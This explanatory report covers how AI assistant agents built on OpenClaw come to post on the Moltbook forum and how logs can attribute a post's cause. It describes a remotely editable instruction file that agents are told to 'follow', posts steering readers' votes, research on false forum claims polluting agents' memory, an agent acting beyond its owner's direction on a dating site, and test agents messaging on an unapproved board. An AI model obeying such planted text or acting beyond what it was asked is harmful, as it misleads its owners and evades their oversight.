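# Who prompted the post? Telling scheduled, owner-requested and self-initiated forum posts by AI assistant agents apart

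## How an assistant agent comes to post on a forum

OpenClaw is a free, open-source program that turns a large language model into a personal assistant. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published it as Warelay in November 2025, called it Clawdbot and then Moltbot in January 2026, and renamed it OpenClaw on 30 January. In February he announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit, the OpenClaw Foundation, would look after the project. The foundation released version 2.0 on 30 August. The program runs on the user's computer or a rented server and connects to a model such as Claude, DeepSeek or one of OpenAI's GPT models. It gives the model tools, files and a schedule, so that the model can run commands, keep notes and send messages. The user talks to it through a chat application such as Signal, Telegram or Discord. An assistant agent is a model that software of this kind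 runs for one person. That person is the agent's owner, and can message it, edit its files and use its accounts.

Moltbook is a forum for AI assistant agents, launched by the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht on 28 January 2026. According to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, he built it by installing OpenClaw on a new Mac mini and describing to the agent a Reddit-like site on which only agents could post directly. Agents write posts, comment and vote in topic boards called submolts, and people can read them. An owner verifies an agent's account by posting a code on X, formerly Twitter. Five days after Schlicht began work, the site claimed to have 1.5 million agents, but owners never verified most of the registered accounts. On 6 June the site listed 2,895,874 registered agents, of which people had verified 206,839. Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March 2026 for an undisclosed sum and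 moved the team into its Superintelligence Labs division, and the site was still running in the autumn.

During Moltbook's first weekend, people shared posts in which agents founded a religion, complained about their owners or proposed a private language. Many thought the agents had decided to do these things themselves, while others suspected that owners were behind the striking posts. Platformer wrote that it can be impossible to tell whether a given post is a bot's own writing or the result of heavy human direction. Still, some event started each post and some text shaped it, and both usually leave traces in files and messages on the owner's side. Which files and messages hold these traces depends on how the software works.

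### From wake-up to published post

An agent needs an account before it can post. Spinner and Illingworth describe the sign-up in *We sent an undercover agent to lurk on Moltbook*, having completed it with their own program. The program sends Moltbook a name and a short description. Moltbook returns an account key (beginning with "moltbook_sk_"), a claim link and a verification code, and the owner opens the link and tweets the code. From then on, Moltbook identifies the agent only by its key, so anyone who has the key can post under the agent's name.

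OpenClaw agents usually learn how to use Moltbook from a skill, a text file that explains to the model how to do a task. Moltbook's skill, skill.md, gives the commands for reading and posting and also contains a request that changes the agent's routine. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.3 million Moltbook posts and 41 archived copies of skill.md, quotes the request. The agent is asked to add a step to its own HEARTBEAT.md file: if 30 minutes have passed since the last Moltbook check, fetch heartbeat.md from Moltbook's server "and follow it", then update the time of the last check.

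Two files are easy to confuse because their names differ only in capitalization. The owner can edit HEARTBEAT.md, which is on the owner's machine, but only the people who run Moltbook can edit heartbeat.md, which is on Moltbook's server. Because the agent fetches a fresh copy of heartbeat.md at each visit, Moltbook can change what many thousands of agents do next without their owners doing anything or, quite possibly, noticing.

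An ordinary post starts with OpenClaw's scheduler, the heartbeat, which fires every 30 minutes by default. Each firing starts a run, in which the program assembles a text for the model, sends it, carries out any tool calls the model returns, and sends back the results, repeating until the model makes no more calls.

The text of a post starts from the agent's files, which Lewis (2026) describes in *Autoreflection*. SOUL.md, the persona file, sets out the agent's character and loads at every activation. IDENTITY.md covers how the agent appears to others. MEMORY.md is a history of earlier runs, which the agent has often compressed itself because a long file leaves less room for the task. The model carries over from one run to the next only what these and other stored files contain. The owner can change any of these files, and so can the agent if it has write access, or an outsider who manages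 to plant instructions in something the agent reads.

The model then works through the checklist in HEARTBEAT.md, reaches the Moltbook step, fetches heartbeat.md and reads the feed. This puts other agents' posts in the same context as the owner's files, and some of those posts contain instructions. Spinner and Illingworth reproduce one, with 26,729 upvotes, that said it would reach the top of the board and told readers that upvoting it made them part of an experiment. They attribute the upvotes to agents acting on what they read. That is plausible, but vote counts from those days are unreliable. Another post from the same period reached 316,416 upvotes, and Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, a blog's survey of the site after its first weekend, concluded that a person must have found a way to inflate the number.

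At this point the model's next output may be a comment, a vote, a post or nothing. Lewis emphasizes that an agent prompted to check Moltbook can still end the run without posting. So a schedule explains why a run took place at half past two, but it does not by itself explain why that run produced a post when the previous five did not. That also depends on the feed, the memory file, the persona and the randomness in how models generate text.

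If the model writes a post, the software sends Moltbook a request that carries the account key and three fields: the submolt, a title and the content. In early February the site enforced a 30-minute wait between posts from one account. Since 25 February it has also required the account to solve a short arithmetic puzzle, in wording that people find hard to read quickly, before the post becomes public. Readers then see a name, a time and a text. The request has no field for what started the run, so the public page doesn't show it.

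### Which instructions were in force, and when

Moltbook rewrote its instruction files several times in the first weeks, so a claim about what it instructed agents to do needs a date. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared consecutive archived copies and found six changes of content between 31 January and about 1 March 2026.

One of these clears up a disagreement about how often agents visit. Zerhoudi and colleagues write in their general account that agents fetch heartbeat.md every 30 minutes. The figure of four hours also circulates, and it belongs to the first eight days: the interval in the file was four hours until 5 February, when Moltbook cut it to 30 minutes. The two clocks are separate. On OpenClaw's default setting an agent woke 48 times a day both before and after the change, but before it only about six of those wake-ups were due to include the forum. Two posts an hour apart therefore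 fit the forum's file badly on 1 February and well on 10 February. (An owner could of course set some other interval, or tell the agent to ignore the forum's.)

The early files were sociable in tone. Zerhoudi and colleagues quote the phrases "communities need participation to thrive" and "be the friend who shows up". The procedure had eight steps. Around 1 March, Moltbook replaced it with a shorter routine that put replying to activity on the agent's own posts first and added the line "Do NOT post just because it's been a while". The number of posts per day then fell by about half. The date is approximate because the Wayback Machine first captured the new version on 5 March.

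The instruction file also suggests subjects. Version 1.12.0 of skill.md, which Lewis consulted between April and July 2026, includes "share something you helped your human with today" and "ask for advice on a tricky problem". Lewis found nothing in it that specifically encouraged reflection, and suspects that the brooding tone of many early posts came from OpenClaw's default files, such as SOUL.md, which begins "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." That is a reasonable guess, but Lewis read the SOUL.md template in April and July, and its wording may have been different in January and February, when the posts were written.

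Archived copies are also missing for some of the dates that matter. The earliest copy Zerhoudi and colleagues obtained is from 30 January, two days after the launch, when several of the most-quoted agents were already posting.

### Other ways a post can start

The heartbeat is the most common route in descriptions of Moltbook. The method in *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) relies on the heartbeat producing regular gaps between an agent's posts, which an owner's prompting disturbs. There are at least four other routes.

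- A scheduled job, which programmers call a cron job, starts a run at a set time with its own prompt. The heartbeat wakes the agent for a general checklist, whereas a job can consist of one order, such as a daily post at nine. Dominus, one of the most active early agents, wrote on 29 January of spending "my cron cycle" reading other agents' posts. An agent's choice of word is thin evidence of how its owner configured it, but at least the term was in use.
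- The owner can send a chat message. The post may then go up within seconds, at any hour, and the forum has no record of the message.
- An outside event can wake the agent. Lewis lists mentions by other accounts and webhooks, which are automatic signals from another web service. The same list includes things that merely shift a run in time: retries after the site has refused a request, a laptop that somebody shut, an owner who ran out of paid model usage. An irregular posting time can thus have a dull technical cause.
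- A person or an ordinary script can use the account key, with no agent run at all. 10a Labs (2026), in *When Agents Talk*, a security firm's study of 228,684 posts, points out that people could post by program through agent accounts in spite of the puzzle. For a time the key did not even have to be one's own, since 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* reported on 31 January that a misconfigured database let anyone post as any agent.

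Spinner and Illingworth's account, MoltbookLurker, belongs under the last heading, and it shows that an "agent" on the forum may have little to do with OpenClaw. It is a Python program that runs a fixed cycle. It fetches recent posts, sends them to Claude Opus 4.5 with instructions to return three to five themes, formats the themes as a post, checks the result for links and mentions of other users, and submits it, at most four times a day. During development, Spinner started each cycle in a trial mode and read the summary before allowing a live post. The model wrote much of the wording but did not choose to post, to write a summary, or to do so on a particular day. On Moltbook, the summaries still look like any other agent's posts.

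### Scheduled, owner-requested and self-initiated posts

With the routes laid out, the categories are simple to define, although the borders need some care.

A scheduled post responds to a standing instruction, which is any text that applies to every run until somebody changes it, such as a line in the owner's files, the prompt of a scheduled job, or the forum's own skill.md and heartbeat.md. An owner-requested post responds to an owner nudge, which is a message from the owner, usually in chat, that prompts a particular post or round of posting. A self-initiated post is one that no message or standing instruction called for.

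Two of these categories often seem to apply. An owner whose agent already visits Moltbook every half hour may also tell it to post now. That post counts as owner-requested, because the owner's message explains why it appeared then. Replies to mentions mostly count as scheduled, because since March heartbeat.md has included an instruction to answer activity on the agent's own posts before doing anything else. If no file covers the case and another agent requested the reply in a message, the reply is not self-initiated, even though the request did not come from the owner. Posts that a person writes and submits with the key fall outside the scheme because no agent made them.

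Under these definitions, few kinds of post on Moltbook can count as self-initiated. Any agent that has followed skill.md has a standing instruction to visit, and the routine it fetches there includes posting as an option. A post from such a visit is scheduled, even if its content is original. A self-initiated post would have to come about some other way, for example if an agent found the forum and registered during an unrelated task, kept posting after its owner had deleted the Moltbook step, or broke off a coding job to complain about it on a forum that its files did not tell it to visit.

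### Trigger and content source

A post's trigger is the event that started the agent's run. Its content source is whatever determined its subject and wording, which may be the owner, an instruction file, other agents' posts or the model itself. Any trigger can occur with any content source, but much of the public argument about Moltbook confused the two.

| Trigger | Owner or a file fixed the subject | Model or feed supplied the subject |
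|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat or scheduled job | A daily job orders a post that promotes the owner's product | An agent wakes, reads the feed and writes about something it found there |
| Owner's chat message | The owner pastes in a text for the agent to post verbatim | The owner writes "Post about whatever you want" |
| Mention or other outside event | An agent answers a question about its owner's project from a prepared text | An agent replies to another agent's argument |
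| None (a person or script uses the key) | A person writes the post | A script posts a model's summary of the day's feed, as MoltbookLurker does |

The two entries in the row for chat messages come from Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, an early collection of posts. The blog's author guesses there that owners' prompts must range from an open invitation to a finished text. As a small test, he also asked his own agent to take part in Moltbook, and its comments came out much like everyone else's. Platformer cited this as one of the signs that bots really do write much of the site. The test is good evidence about content, because it shows that the model can produce this kind of text without an owner dictating it. It isn't evidence that agents post on their own initiative, and if anything it suggests the opposite, since every comment in the test was owner-requested.

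Owners can also decide what a post says without ever asking for one. 10a Labs argues strongly that the owner's files determine what an agent believes, how it communicates and which topics it takes up, and calls the result "delegated agency". The clearest cases are agents with a stock persona. Astral Codex Ten describes one called Captain Clawd that talks like a pirate in every post, and assumes, surely rightly, that its owner wrote a prompt telling it to. A subtler case is eudaemon_0, most notorious for campaigning for encrypted messaging between agents. The campaign alarmed some human readers until it turned out that the agent's owner had made the messaging app it favoured. Astral Codex Ten read this as loyalty to the owner, perhaps with some direct steering.

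It can be hard to tell what an owner contributed to a post. AI-Noon, an agent that reminds a family of prayer times, commented on questions of memory and identity from the standpoint of Islamic scholarship. Astral Codex Ten thought this was a side effect of its task, which had put the model into an Islamic frame of mind. Lewis instead describes an agent whose configuration already contained Sufi traditions alongside the prayer reminders. The agent's public posts fit both accounts, so they don't show whether its owner largely supplied the religious content or nobody asked for it.

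Zerhoudi and colleagues compared agents' profiles with those of the X accounts that had claimed them and found almost no shared vocabulary, 1.9% on average. They concluded that agents rarely inherit their owner's identity and instead invent a new one. This is weak evidence against the 10a Labs view. 71.1% of the owners' accounts had a default picture and no biography, so most agents had little to inherit from. 10a Labs was also referring to the SOUL.md on the owner's machine, and an owner's X biography is a poor substitute for that file. How far owners' files steer content across the whole site remains an open question, since those files are private.

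### A worked example: "go post and shit"

On 29 January 2026, the day after the launch, an agent called S1nth published a post titled "I've Been Alive for 4 Hours and I Already Have Opinions", which Lewis reprints. S1nth writes that it named itself at about two in the afternoon, got an email address and a Twitter account, and found Moltbook. After listing what it has learned so far, it says its owner "literally philosophied me into existence this afternoon" and told it to "go post and shit" while he scrolled on his phone.

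If its own account is accurate, the post is owner-requested, because a chat message from the owner triggered it. The message left the subject entirely open. Two items on S1nth's list come from the feed: another agent was trading stock options to pay for its owner's boat, and a post by Dominus had set off a long discussion of consciousness. A joke about Descartes comes from the owner's X biography, and the rest comes from the agent's own short history. The model chose the items and supplied the swagger, unless the persona file influenced them. The post can therefore be cited as a case of an agent posting because its owner told it to and, with less certainty, as a case of an agent finding its own things to say.

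The evidence for the trigger, however, is a sentence in the post, and models make things up. Lewis notes that the figure S1nth gave for the Dominus discussion, 76 comments, may be wrong or may be a joke. The remark about the owner could be just as unreliable. Even if the owner did say it, he may have said it an hour earlier, and a heartbeat run with his words in its memory file could have produced the same post. The forum page cannot settle this, but the record of the run on the owner's machine would. It is also unclear exactly what standing instructions S1nth had on 29 January, because the earliest archived copies of Moltbook's files are from after that date.

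On 2 February S1nth posted again, a short piece on the ship of Theseus that mentioned no request. An owner nudge covers one post or one round of posting, so the owner's casual remark four days earlier probably doesn't extend to this one. But if the agent had copied the remark into MEMORY.md, the model would have read it again in later runs, and it would have become a standing instruction. The text of the second post doesn't show whether this happened.

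### When the owner's file says "take initiative"

Suppose an owner writes "take initiative" in SOUL.md but never mentions forums. A week later, without any message from the owner, the agent opens a forum account and posts. Did that standing instruction call for the post?

There are reasonable arguments for answering yes. The owner wanted unrequested action, and without that line the agent might well have stayed quiet. But if any text that made a post more likely counts as calling for it, then so does the line about "becoming someone" in OpenClaw's default SOUL.md, and so does nearly every persona file. Because these files load at each run, no post by an OpenClaw agent could, by definition, be self-initiated.

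This report therefore treats a standing instruction as calling for a post only if it mentions posting, or taking part in a forum, as something for the agent to do. "Take initiative" mentions no activity, so a post that follows from it alone is self-initiated, and any report of such a post should quote the line. A post made under "Take initiative on Moltbook" is scheduled, because it tells the agent to take part in a forum. An instruction that leaves posting optional, as the forum's heartbeat.md does, still counts.

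The rule classes as self-initiated some posts that an owner was quietly hoping for, so "self-initiated" is a weaker claim than "spontaneous" or "unprompted". The rule only determines what somebody asked for. Testing whether the vague line in the file caused the post requires running the agent again without that line.

Some real cases are borderline. In February 2026, news reports described a student who had set up his OpenClaw agent to explore what it could do and to connect to platforms for agents, such as Moltbook. He later discovered that, without his explicit direction, it had created a profile for him on MoltMatch, a dating site where agents act for their owners, and was screening possible matches. Under the rule, creating the profile was not the agent's own initiative, because he had told it to connect to platforms for agents. Screening matches is closer to the agent's own initiative,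 since nothing in the reported instruction mentioned dating or choosing people.

Agents can also write their own standing instructions. A model with write access to HEARTBEAT.md can add a line that makes it post every morning. Moltbook's skill.md in effect relies on this, since it includes an instruction for the agent to insert the Moltbook step. Every post that results from such a line is scheduled. Any initiative would be in the run that added the line, so that is the run to check for whether a message or file, such as skill.md, contained an instruction to make the edit.

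## What the logs record about the cause of a post

Moltbook's public page has no field for the cause of a post, but OpenClaw keeps records on the owner's machine that often contain it. They cover the messages that reached the model, the tools it used and the jobs the scheduler started. The records are mainly for restoring the model's context and debugging, so anyone who wants to know why a post appeared has to piece the answer together from them.

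### What OpenClaw stores on the owner's machine

OpenClaw divides an agent's activity into sessions, each a continuing conversation with its own transcript. According to OpenClaw's *Session state on disk*, the transcript is an append-only series of entries that holds the conversation, the model's tool calls and summaries of older material. Each entry has its own identifier and its parent's, so a reader can trace the chain back from any entry. Earlier versions wrote each transcript to a text file, while current versions store all of an agent's transcripts in one SQLite database file. In both cases, the files are on the machine that runs the gateway, OpenClaw's main process. If the gateway is remote, the owner won't find them on the Mac they chat from, according to OpenClaw's *Session management deep dive*, which covers the older text files.

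Every session also has a key, which is a clue to what started a run. According to OpenClaw's *Session keys, ids, and transcript events*, the key for the owner's direct chat ends in "main", and the key for a scheduled job with its own session contains "cron" and the job's identifier. A webhook's key begins with "hook". Heartbeat runs use the main session by default, and the key then does not distinguish them from the owner's chat.

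Heartbeats are also easy to mistake for the owner, because the gateway sends the heartbeat prompt to the model word for word as a user message. OpenClaw's current documentation, *Heartbeat*, describes transcript markers that distinguish a heartbeat poll from a scheduled job's wake-up, a finished background command or another session event. If a log lacks these markers, an investigator can look for the prompt's wording. The default in OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026) on 7 January was "Read HEARTBEAT.md if exists. Consider outstanding tasks.", followed by a request to check up on the owner during the day. The default now includes the sentence "Do not infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats." If the January wording was still in use when Moltbook launched three weeks later, every default heartbeat that week invited the model to act on old requests.

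Another session can also send a message into the chat. According to OpenClaw's *Transcript hygiene*, OpenClaw now stores such a message with a provenance field, "inter_session", and puts a marker before the text showing that it did not come from the user. The stored role is still "user" because model providers expect that. Versions before 2026.2.13 had no provenance field for these messages, a flaw that GitLab's security advisory *GHSA-w5c7-9qqw-6645* (2026) rates as high severity. A log from Moltbook's first two weeks can therefore contain an entry that looks exactly like an owner's request but came from another session.

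The lastInteractionAt field records the time of the last real message from a person or chat channel. Heartbeats and scheduled jobs do not change it. If it is a day older than the post, no chat message started the run. But the owner's next message overwrites it.

The most useful record for attribution is probably the timeline of each run that OpenClaw captures by default, found in its *Trajectory bundles*. It contains the system prompt, the prompt that the program submitted, each tool call with its arguments (minus secrets), and each result. Unlike the transcript, which mainly preserves the conversation, the timeline preserves the input the model had when it acted, including the text of files that OpenClaw loaded without a tool call.

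Scheduled jobs have a separate history. In OpenClaw's *Manage automations*, each run has its own identifier and a link to its recorded conversation, and the stored job includes information about who created it.

### Tracing a post back to its cause

With these records at hand, the search takes four steps.

1. Find the call that created the post. The title and the time should be enough to identify it, and the next entry should hold the server's reply.
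2. Find the run to which the call belongs. In the transcript this means following the parent identifiers back to the message that opened the run. In the per-run timeline, the call and the opening prompt are already together.
3. Read what started the run, from the session key, the marker, the provenance field and the text of the opening message.
4. Search everything else the model had in its context for a request that still applied. That includes earlier messages in the session, summaries, SOUL.md, MEMORY.md, daily notes, the job's own prompt and the files fetched from Moltbook. It also includes the heartbeat checklist, which current versions keep in the database and call "monitor scratch".

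In step 3, the text of the opening message matters even when the session key seems to show who prompted the post. An owner can start a scheduled job by hand with one command, and can use another to send the agent a line of text and wake it immediately through the heartbeat. Both runs look automatic, although the owner chose when they started and, with the heartbeat command, supplied some of the text.

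A scheduled job's history can also include a post that the owner requested. When an owner asks for much the same thing several times, the agent offers to turn it into a scheduled job. If the owner agrees, according to OpenClaw's *How automations work*, the agent creates the job, runs it once immediately as a test, and removes it if the test fails. Suppose the job is to post a gardening tip on Moltbook each morning. The test run might post at 4:20 in the afternoon, and its entry appears in the job's history like any other. That post is owner-requested because the owner's confirmation in chat started it. The next morning's post, from the same job with the same prompt, is scheduled.

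If step 3 leads to a heartbeat and step 4 finds only the forum's own routine, the post is scheduled. If neither step finds a message or an instruction that called for the post, it is a candidate for a self-initiated one. It is only a candidate because the records may be incomplete, and the message or instruction that prompted it may be missing.

### A Monday request and a Wednesday post

The log below is invented. The agent has the January heartbeat prompt and a Moltbook step in HEARTBEAT.md, and its owner is building a website where people swap seeds. A new session begins with the owner's first message after four in the morning, which was the default in the older documentation. (Current versions continue the same session unless the owner sets a reset.)

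| Line | Time | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mon 18:02 | Owner's chat message: the seed site is nearly ready, mention it on Moltbook some time this week |
| 2 | Mon 18:02 | Tool call: add "mention seed site on Moltbook this week" to MEMORY.md |
| 3 | Mon 18:03 | Agent's reply to the owner: noted |
| 4 | Mon 18:30 | Heartbeat prompt; the agent reads the feed and ends the run without posting |
| 5 | Tue 09:15 | New session; owner's chat message about a dentist's appointment |
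| 6 | Wed 14:00 | Heartbeat prompt |
| 7 | Wed 14:00 | Per-run timeline: the system prompt, including MEMORY.md |
| 8 | Wed 14:01 | Tool calls: fetch heartbeat.md and the feed from Moltbook |
| 9 | Wed 14:02 | Tool call: create a post titled "A place to swap seeds" |
| 10 | Wed 14:02 | Result: Moltbook accepts the post |
| 11 | Wed 14:03 | Tool call: delete the line about the seed site from MEMORY.md |

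The table leaves out the 86 heartbeat runs between lines 4 and 6, none of which produced a post.

The post is owner-requested: a heartbeat triggered it, but the owner had chosen its subject two days before. Line 9 is the call that created the post, and its run opens at line 6 with the ordinary heartbeat prompt. In the fourth step, line 7 shows that the model had a note about the seed site in its context, and lines 1 and 2 show that the note came from the owner. Someone who skipped that step would record the post as scheduled, and the owner's last message would seem to confirm this, since it came almost 29 hours earlier and was about a dentist.

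The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table. Monday's chat and Wednesday's run are in different sessions, so the transcript containing the post doesn't include the request. The note is also gone from MEMORY.md by the time anyone looks. Without the per-run timeline, a reader of Wednesday's transcript would have only line 11, the deletion, as a sign that the note had existed.

If the owner had instead written "keep Moltbook up to date about the site", the note would have been a standing instruction, and posts made under it would count as scheduled.

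Even a complete log shows what was in the model's context, not which part of it led to the post. In this case there isn't much doubt that the note did, because the post is about the site mentioned in the note. If the note had been "be more active on Moltbook" and the feed had been full of posts by gardeners, either the note or the feed could explain the post, and only a rerun without the note could show which did.

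### Where the trace breaks

When a conversation grows too long for the model, OpenClaw writes a summary of the older part into the transcript, and later runs receive the summary and the most recent messages. The original messages normally stay in the transcript, although one setting makes the program continue in a shortened copy. An investigator needs the original messages to learn what the owner asked for, and the summary to learn how that request was worded when the model posted. If "mention it some time this week" became "wants the site promoted on Moltbook" in the summary, the model acted on a request that the owner never made in those words. Just before summarising, OpenClaw can also run a turn that the owner doesn't see, in which the model saves notes to its memory files, so a note like the one in line 2 may appear hours after the message it is based on.

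Automatic deletion is the greater problem for old posts. By default, OpenClaw currently deletes the separate session of a scheduled job after 24 hours, the job's run history after seven days and the per-run timeline after 14 days. It also caps each session at 10 MiB and drops the oldest events first, so a busy session loses the start of its timeline sooner. The owner can also switch the timeline off. The older documentation gives 30 days as the limit for stale sessions and for transcripts archived after a reset. A main session in daily use may well outlast these limits, but an owner asked in April about a post from 30 January could easily have lost the records that showed what prompted it.

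The remaining records are in files that the owner controls. OpenClaw's transcripts are append-only, but a person with access to the disk can still delete lines from them. In the older design, the documentation described the file that lists the sessions as safe to edit. An owner who wanted the seed post to look like the agent's own idea could remove lines 1 to 3 and line 11, then restart the agent. Memory files are even weaker evidence. If the agent changes MEMORY.md, the log records a tool call, but if the owner changes it in a text editor, the only trace may be the file's modification time. Even an honest owner may remove evidence this way, because tidying up an agent's notes is ordinary.

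A third difficulty is that the heartbeat and the owner's chat share a session and form one conversation. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied how this affects an agent's later behaviour. The researchers built MissClaw, a closed replica of Moltbook, and connected agents running the OpenClaw version of 24 January. The agents came across misleading claims there during heartbeat runs, and the researchers then tested how the agents handled users' tasks in software security, financial decisions and academic references.

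In the same session, the false claims misled the agents in up to 61% of cases, most strongly when many other agents appeared to agree. Routine saving moved the false content into long-term memory at rates of up to 91%, and its influence on behaviour in a new session reached 76%. These are the highest figures the researchers found, so they don't describe a typical agent. The effect still carried over between sessions when Zhang and colleagues mixed the false posts with harmless ones. The saved notes usually lost their source, and the agent later presented the content as its own knowledge.

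The attribution procedure therefore cannot assume that a line in MEMORY.md came from the owner. If neither line 1 nor line 2 had survived, the note about the seed site could have come from the owner, another agent's post or the model. Chat presumably also influences forum posts, because a heartbeat run has the owner's recent messages in its context, and an offhand remark there could shape a post without any note. But Zhang and colleagues measured only how forum content affected the agent's work for its user, so their percentages don't measure how often a remark in chat ends up in a post.

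On 16 February a contributor proposed that OpenClaw delete from the transcript any heartbeat turn that had nothing to report. This would keep some forum content out of the chat, but it would also remove the record of what the agent read. According to the current documentation, the chat window hides such turns, but the transcript can still contain them. Another change makes the cause of a post easier to trace. On 14 March, according to a commit note with OpenClaw's *Generated Docs Artifacts* (2026), OpenClaw added an option that gives each heartbeat a fresh session, mainly to save money, since it reduces a run from about 100,000 tokens to between 2,000 and 5,000. With this option on, which is not the default, a chat remark can reach a scheduled run only through a file, and step 4 becomes much shorter.

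Finally, the search may fail at step 1 because the log contains no call that created the post. A person or a script may have used the account key directly, the agent may have run on a second machine, or the relevant entries may have expired. OpenClaw's scheduler can also run a plain command without involving the model. If that command is a script that posts to Moltbook, the run appears in the job history but not in the agent's conversation.

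### What the forum's server can see

Moltbook's server holds a different record, which owners cannot edit. Spinner and Illingworth found when they built their program that an agent has no lasting connection to the site. It sends a status request on a timer and includes its account key with every request. The server can therefore log when each account checked its status, fetched heartbeat.md, read the feed and posted, along with network details such as the IP address.

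The order of these requests gives some indication of what prompted a post. A status check followed by a fetch of heartbeat.md, a look at the feed and a post resembles a routine visit, while a post with no reading before it looks more like a direct order or somebody typing a command. Neither pattern is reliable. An owner who tells the agent in chat to look at Moltbook and post something will probably produce the routine pattern, and so might a script that reads the feed first, as Spinner and Illingworth's does.

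The owner's chat never passes through Moltbook. For the invented log, the server would have records of the requests behind lines 4 and 8 to 10 and those from the heartbeats in between, but not of Monday's message. For attribution, the server's records are mainly useful as a check on the owner. If an owner produced a log to show that a heartbeat run made a post, the times in it would have to match the server's. If the server had recorded a visit that was missing from the owner's log, other entries might be missing too.

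Network details can also help to identify the software that sent a request. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, set up a website and recorded visits from people, three conventional crawlers and six agent products (AutoGen, Browser Use, Skyvern, and the agents of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT). They compared the timing of requests, how each visitor opened an encrypted connection, its web request headers, and its behaviour in the browser, such as mouse movements and clicks. A simple classifier that combined four features told the products, crawlers and people apart with 100% accuracy. After only three requests, its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false detections, was above 60%.

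The researchers got the perfect score on their own site, with a short list of products that did not include OpenClaw. The method would also be harder to apply on Moltbook. Claude's and Gemini's agents had almost identical network settings, and Kang and colleagues could tell them apart only by how they used the mouse and keyboard. That evidence would not exist for an agent that posts through Moltbook's programming interface.

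More fundamentally, the classifier sorts visits by product, and the same product can post with or without a request from its owner. In the experiment, every agent visited the site because a researcher had prompted it, so the data contain no self-initiated or scheduled visits. Two OpenClaw agents on the same settings would look alike even if one had just received an order from its owner and the other had started on its own. The method might help catch people who use an agent's key from an ordinary browser, but it would do less well against a person at the agent's own computer. If the owner runs the posting command from skill.md in a terminal there, the server receives the same kind of request, from the same address, as it would from the agent.

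METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had much better records to work from in an investigation it published in August 2026 of test agents at OpenAI that had exchanged messages on a board nobody had approved. Complete records of the agents' runs existed, so outside researchers could study the messages alongside what the agents had been doing when they posted them. One company had run all of those agents, whereas the equivalent records for Moltbook are on the private machines of many thousands of owners.

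## Regular posting intervals as a sign of a schedule

Without access to an owner's machine, a researcher has only Moltbook's public pages to work from. *The Moltbook Illusion*, by Li of Tsinghua University's School of Economics and Management, uses the times of the posts. The reasoning is that an agent that checks the forum every four hours should post at fairly even intervals, while an owner prompts an agent whenever he has a free moment or an idea, so the intervals are irregular. If that holds, an account's post times give some indication of whether a schedule or a person prompted its posts.

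Li labels accounts "autonomous" or "human-influenced". In this report's terms, an autonomous account's posts are scheduled and a human-influenced account's posts are mostly owner-requested. The scheme has no category for self-initiated posts. If an agent broke off a coding job to complain about it on a forum, it would do so during a run its owner had started, at whatever hour the owner was working, and the irregular timing would count towards the human-influenced label. So even a flawless version of the method could only identify scheduled accounts.

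### From post times to one number

The calculation takes an account's posts in order of time, measures the gaps between them, and divides the spread of the gaps by their average:

$$\text{CoV} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the gaps}}{\text{mean gap}}$$

The coefficient of variation (CoV) is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean. Dividing by the mean makes it possible to compare accounts that post at different rates. An agent that posts every hour, give or take six minutes, and one that posts every ten hours, give or take an hour, both have a CoV of 0.1.

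Li excludes gaps shorter than one second, which probably come from duplicate submissions, and classifies only accounts with at least five posts, which means at least four gaps. Li also excludes comments, because agents often write them in reaction to something and they would obscure the schedule.

Two invented accounts have six posts each. The gaps between the first account's posts are 4.0, 4.1, 3.9, 4.0 and 4.0 hours. Their mean is 4.0 hours and their standard deviation about 0.06, so the coefficient of variation (CoV) is about 0.02. The gaps between the second account's posts are 0.2, 11, 0.5, 26 and 1.3 hours. Their mean is 7.8 hours and their standard deviation 9.9, so the CoV is about 1.3. Li would label the first account autonomous and the second human-influenced.

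(These figures divide the squared deviations by the number of gaps. Some software divides by one less, which gives 1.4 for the second account. Li's description does not specify which, and for an account with only four gaps the choice can move a CoV of 0.45 to 0.52, across one of the thresholds.)

### What Li found

The data cover 226,938 posts and 55,932 accounts, from the launch to 10 February 2026. Of these accounts, 9,838 had the five posts needed.

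| CoV | Li's class | Accounts | Share of the 9,838 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Very regular | 584 | 5.9% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Regular | 926 | 9.4% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Mixed | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | Irregular | 3,722 | 37.8% |
| Above 2.0 | Very irregular | 1,665 | 16.9% |

Li labels the two regular classes (15.3% together) autonomous and the two irregular classes (54.8% together) human-influenced. The remaining 29.9% are in between.

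These are shares of only the accounts that Li could classify. The other 46,094, or 82% of all the accounts in the data, had posted fewer than five times. Li labelled less than 3% of all the accounts autonomous and less than 10% human-influenced, so the study gives no estimate of how much of Moltbook as a whole was automatic.

The thresholds come from statistical convention about what counts as a large spread, not from measurements of agents whose schedules were known. A CoV of 1 does have a natural meaning, though. It is the value expected in the long run if posts appear at random moments, at a steady average rate and regardless of when the last one went up. The median account in Li's data had a CoV of 1.08, so a typical account was about as irregular as random posting.

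### Agents that visit without posting

A schedule fixes when an agent wakes, but the agent can end a visit without posting, and the CoV measures the gaps between posts. This report calculates how much skipped posts affect the CoV, a calculation that is not in Li's paper.

Suppose an agent wakes every $T$ hours and posts with probability $p$ each time, whatever it did on earlier visits. The gap between two posts is then $T$ multiplied by $K$, the number of visits it takes to get the next post. The chance that $K$ equals $k$ is the chance of $k-1$ visits without a post followed by one with a post:

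$$P(K=k) = (1-p)^{k-1}\,p$$

This is the geometric distribution, with mean $1/p$ and variance $(1-p)/p^2$. The mean gap is therefore $T/p$ and the standard deviation is $T\sqrt{1-p}/p$. In the CoV, both $T$ and the $p$ underneath cancel:

$$\text{CoV} = \frac{T\sqrt{1-p}/p}{T/p} = \sqrt{1-p}$$

So only the chance of posting matters, not the length of the cycle. The value falls below 0.5 only when $1-p < 0.25$, or $p > 0.75$, which means the agent posts on more than three visits out of four.

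| Chance of posting per visit | Mean gap on a four-hour cycle | CoV | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
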